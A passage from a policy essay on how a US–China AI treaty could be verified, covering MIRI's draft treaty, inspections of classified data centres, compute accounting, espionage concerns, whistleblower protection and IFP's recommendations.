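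The inspection order must come from an Executive Council that initially has two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus. Either could veto an inspection of its own territory, or a finding that it had broken the treaty, much as the Soviet Union could have blocked a complaint in the UN Security Council. The CWC avoids this problem because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it. An AI treaty could get a similar result by letting either leading power order an inspection alone.

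A government can veto an inspection, but the treaty may still permit other parties to attack the building. Article XII lets a party with credible evidence of a forbidden project take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes. Except in emergencies, it must try measures such as sanctions first. It must publish its reasons, and the other parties agree not to retaliate if the action meets the treaty's conditions. The threat of attack might persuade a government to let the inspectors in. But a government whose defence ministry was hit by a missile would probably retaliate despite its promise.

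*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a related objection to *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario. It argues that two governments able to cripple each other's AI would first want to know how they would settle lesser disputes, and that the scenario leaves these to bargaining and threats between presidents. A member of the project replied that even a loose arrangement with open research would be better than the present situation. MIRI's draft sets out far more procedure, but it has two members and a consensus rule, so its hardest disputes would probably end in the same kind of bargaining.

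### How inspectors could check a classified site

Under the CWC's rules for managed access, a host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to pick a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. It may also limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present. If it withholds full access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the concern another way. The rules for challenge inspections remain largely untested, because no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

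At the ministry's data centre, guards could turn off the screens, cover unrelated equipment and escort inspectors to servers that the inspectors had chosen at random. Suppose the 20,000 chips are in 2,500 servers and the ministry has misdescribed 5 per cent of them. Inspectors who open 60 servers would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

They would not have to read a single file to do this.

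In its draft, MIRI asks governments to avoid housing AI chips alongside unrelated computers, because a mixed site might be harder to check. An agreement could go further and keep AI data centres apart from sensitive military facilities, so that inspectors could reach the chips without passing a command bunker or a weapons store. START I similarly barred intercontinental missiles from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier. Separation would be expensive for an army that had already put its chips on a base, and it would not help inspectors find a secret data centre.

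Inspectors do not always need to enter a site. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned intermediate-range missiles, they could watch the gates of certain former missile factories for up to 13 years. They could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Inspectors at a data centre's gate could look for chips going in or out, though chips are much easier to hide than missiles.

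A count of the chips doesn't reveal what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest a form of bookkeeping, in which a data centre records its work, inspectors verify the records, and the host shows that too little chip time remains for a forbidden run. The ministry's 20,000 chips provide 1.04 million chip-weeks a year. A 10²⁶ run takes about 160,000:

160,000 ÷ 1,040,000 ≈ 15 per cent

Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 85 per cent of the chips' time to rule out one such run in a year. MIRI's threshold is 10²⁴ operations. A run of that size takes only 1,600 chip-weeks, or 0.15 per cent of the total, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.8 per cent, which would leave a ministry almost no room for private work.

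Several methods could show what kind of work the chips are doing without showing its content. Inspectors could meter the chips' power use and infer from the pattern whether the chips are training a model or running one. Scher and Thiergart think such readings would probably be unreliable against a state determined to deceive. They are more hopeful about dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The chips could still run a finished model, because text takes up little space, but the groups could not efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data they would need to train a model together.

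On its own, one group of 128 H100s would need about 24 years to reach 10²⁶ operations, but only about nine days to reach 10²³, the most that MIRI's draft would allow for further training of an existing model. Slow cables could therefore enforce a rule that let the ministry run frontier models but not train new ones, but they would not stop it from adapting the models it had. They would also work less well if researchers learned to train models over slower connections.

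Inspectors could also check the ministry's records by repeating a sample of its work in a data centre that both sides trusted. But no such data centre exists, and the ministry would have to send its code and data there. MIRI cites an estimate that developing controls inside chips that could resist a capable state would take two to five years. Until then, its draft treaty would require chips to stay switched off wherever inspectors could not get enough assurance.

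### Is inspection a licence for espionage?

Inspections can expose the secrets of both governments and companies. In January 1999, *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that American intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Friedman points out that even a well-designed system requires each side to trust the inspectors and the monitoring equipment, and to trust the other government not to use visits for spying. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the American drug industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets. The paper proposes inspecting only the largest clusters.

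MIRI's draft would do little to reassure a defence ministry, because the technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. China would therefore receive anything the Pentagon disclosed to that body. The draft does forbid inspectors approving a training run to remove data or storage devices from the site, and challenge inspectors are to pass on only relevant information. But a classified site would need a stricter rule, under which inspectors reported only whether the site complied and left the underlying data there.

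The nuclear record is more encouraging. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how states accepted inspectors and video cameras near sensitive centrifuge designs, and how Washington and Moscow let each other's inspectors stand close to missiles and warheads. Under New START, the host country opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without learning their design. The IAEA also gathers encrypted data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors around the world.

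This record shows that governments can let others count an object without revealing its design, but it is weaker evidence about software. Glimpsing a warhead doesn't give an inspector the weapon, but someone who plants a device on a data centre's network might copy an entire model. I think the espionage objection is strong against any method that reads code or connects to the ministry's network, and fairly weak against counting servers or measuring electricity at the fence. Those simpler checks could limit the size of a state programme, though they would reveal little about its work.

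### Would a great power open such sites?

The Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory for much of the Cold War, and afterwards Russia kept its military biological sites closed until the trilateral visits stalled. The United States can also block inspections, because its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention allows the president to refuse any that may threaten national security.

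But both governments have opened very secret military sites to inspectors when they wanted something in return. In the first few years of START I, the two sides carried out hundreds of inspections. Each also shared almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities.

Whether China would do so for AI is much less certain. The nuclear examples come from treaties between Washington and Moscow, which China never joined. Those treaties also limited weapons that both sides already had in large numbers, whereas an AI cap might freeze one side's lead. The critic of *Plan A* doubts that Beijing will see a need for such an invasive deal, since China leads in many other industries and may not expect to fall far behind in AI. The AI Futures Project conceded that this would weaken China's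 motive for a deal but thought it would strengthen Washington's.

The evidence supports asking for limited access first. A government that refuses to let foreigners read its training data might still accept a register of large clusters, a power meter and a few random counts. Rejecting these measures because they fall short of full inspection would be a mistake.

### Protecting people who report hidden work

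None of these checks works at a site inspectors don't know about, and finding an undeclared site may depend on someone who works there. MIRI's draft protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report violations in good faith, as well as relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk. It cancels any secrecy contract that would stop them from reporting and treats retaliation as a breach of the treaty. Parties must offer them asylum, travel documents and safe transit.

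The asylum in MIRI's draft has precedents. An American law of 1949 let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and another in 1992 offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons or other advanced technology. In both cases, however, the United States was admitting other countries' insiders. MIRI's draft would also require it to protect an NSA employee who told an international body, and therefore Beijing, about a secret American data centre, an act most governments would call treason.

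A narrower promise might be acceptable: the treaty could protect someone who reported the location of an undeclared cluster and roughly how many chips it contained, but not someone who revealed what the chips were working on. Even so, this would do little to protect a Chinese or American engineer whose own security service reached them first. The asylum offer is more useful, because the other side can honour it without the consent of the engineer's government.

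Whistleblower protection also depends on what the agreement covers. Under a company-only limit, an engineer who exposed a ministry's training run would have no violation to report and would be leaking a secret. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would protect people who disclosed security flaws, lawbreaking or dangers to the public. The Institute for Progress thinks it would be effective. The bill would help most with work at companies, including work a company was secretly doing for the state.

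### What governments could prepare now

IFP's 2026 plan makes 23 recommendations for managing the risks of automated AI research, on subjects from cybersecurity to electricity supply. Only some of them concern verification or talks with other countries, and IFP does not propose a treaty. It warns that any reliable international agreement signed today would probably need intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. IFP says barely 50 people in the world work on the technology that might allow less intrusive measures.

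IFP wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry to build test clusters and eventually a fully verifiable data centre. One proposal is a contest in which teams would run real AI work under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that someone else had cheated. This is a good idea, because testing an inspection method only on honest hosts does little to show whether it would work on a hostile one. IFP also asks American intelligence agencies to improve their methods of finding large foreign clusters.

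IFP suggests that the two governments use the talks with China to agree on guidelines for managing the risks when AI automates AI research. It also suggests they discuss which verification tools each would accept and whether the two states or a third party should do the auditing. Definitions would be a useful third subject, because arguments over them helped to stall the visits to Russian laboratories. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that participants in its AI dialogue have already published three studies of terminology.

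MIRI sketches a possible sequence in which the United States and China first issue a joint declaration, then exchange confidential annual reports on the purpose and capabilities of their most consequential AI systems and on the locations and capacities of their data centres. They would also warn each other before large training runs. Caps would come only after these steps. If the reports included military systems, each government would learn something about the other's state programmes before it had to limit its own.

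None of IFP's recommendations would limit what a government's own agencies may build. The plan combines talks on verification with tighter controls on chip sales to China and more spying on Chinese laboratories. IFP argues that a larger American lead would give Washington more time and leverage. Beijing may conclude that the talks are meant to preserve that lead, especially if they cover only companies.

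IFP's proposal for a small, highly secure US government cluster could help to correct this. The cluster is meant to protect models from theft, and a first version would cost an estimated $37 million to $50 million. The government could also use it to rehearse inspections of a classified site, with its own intelligence officers playing the foreign inspectors. If they could confirm the number of chips and the absence of large training runs without learning anything secret, the Pentagon would have less reason to refuse the same inspection by China.
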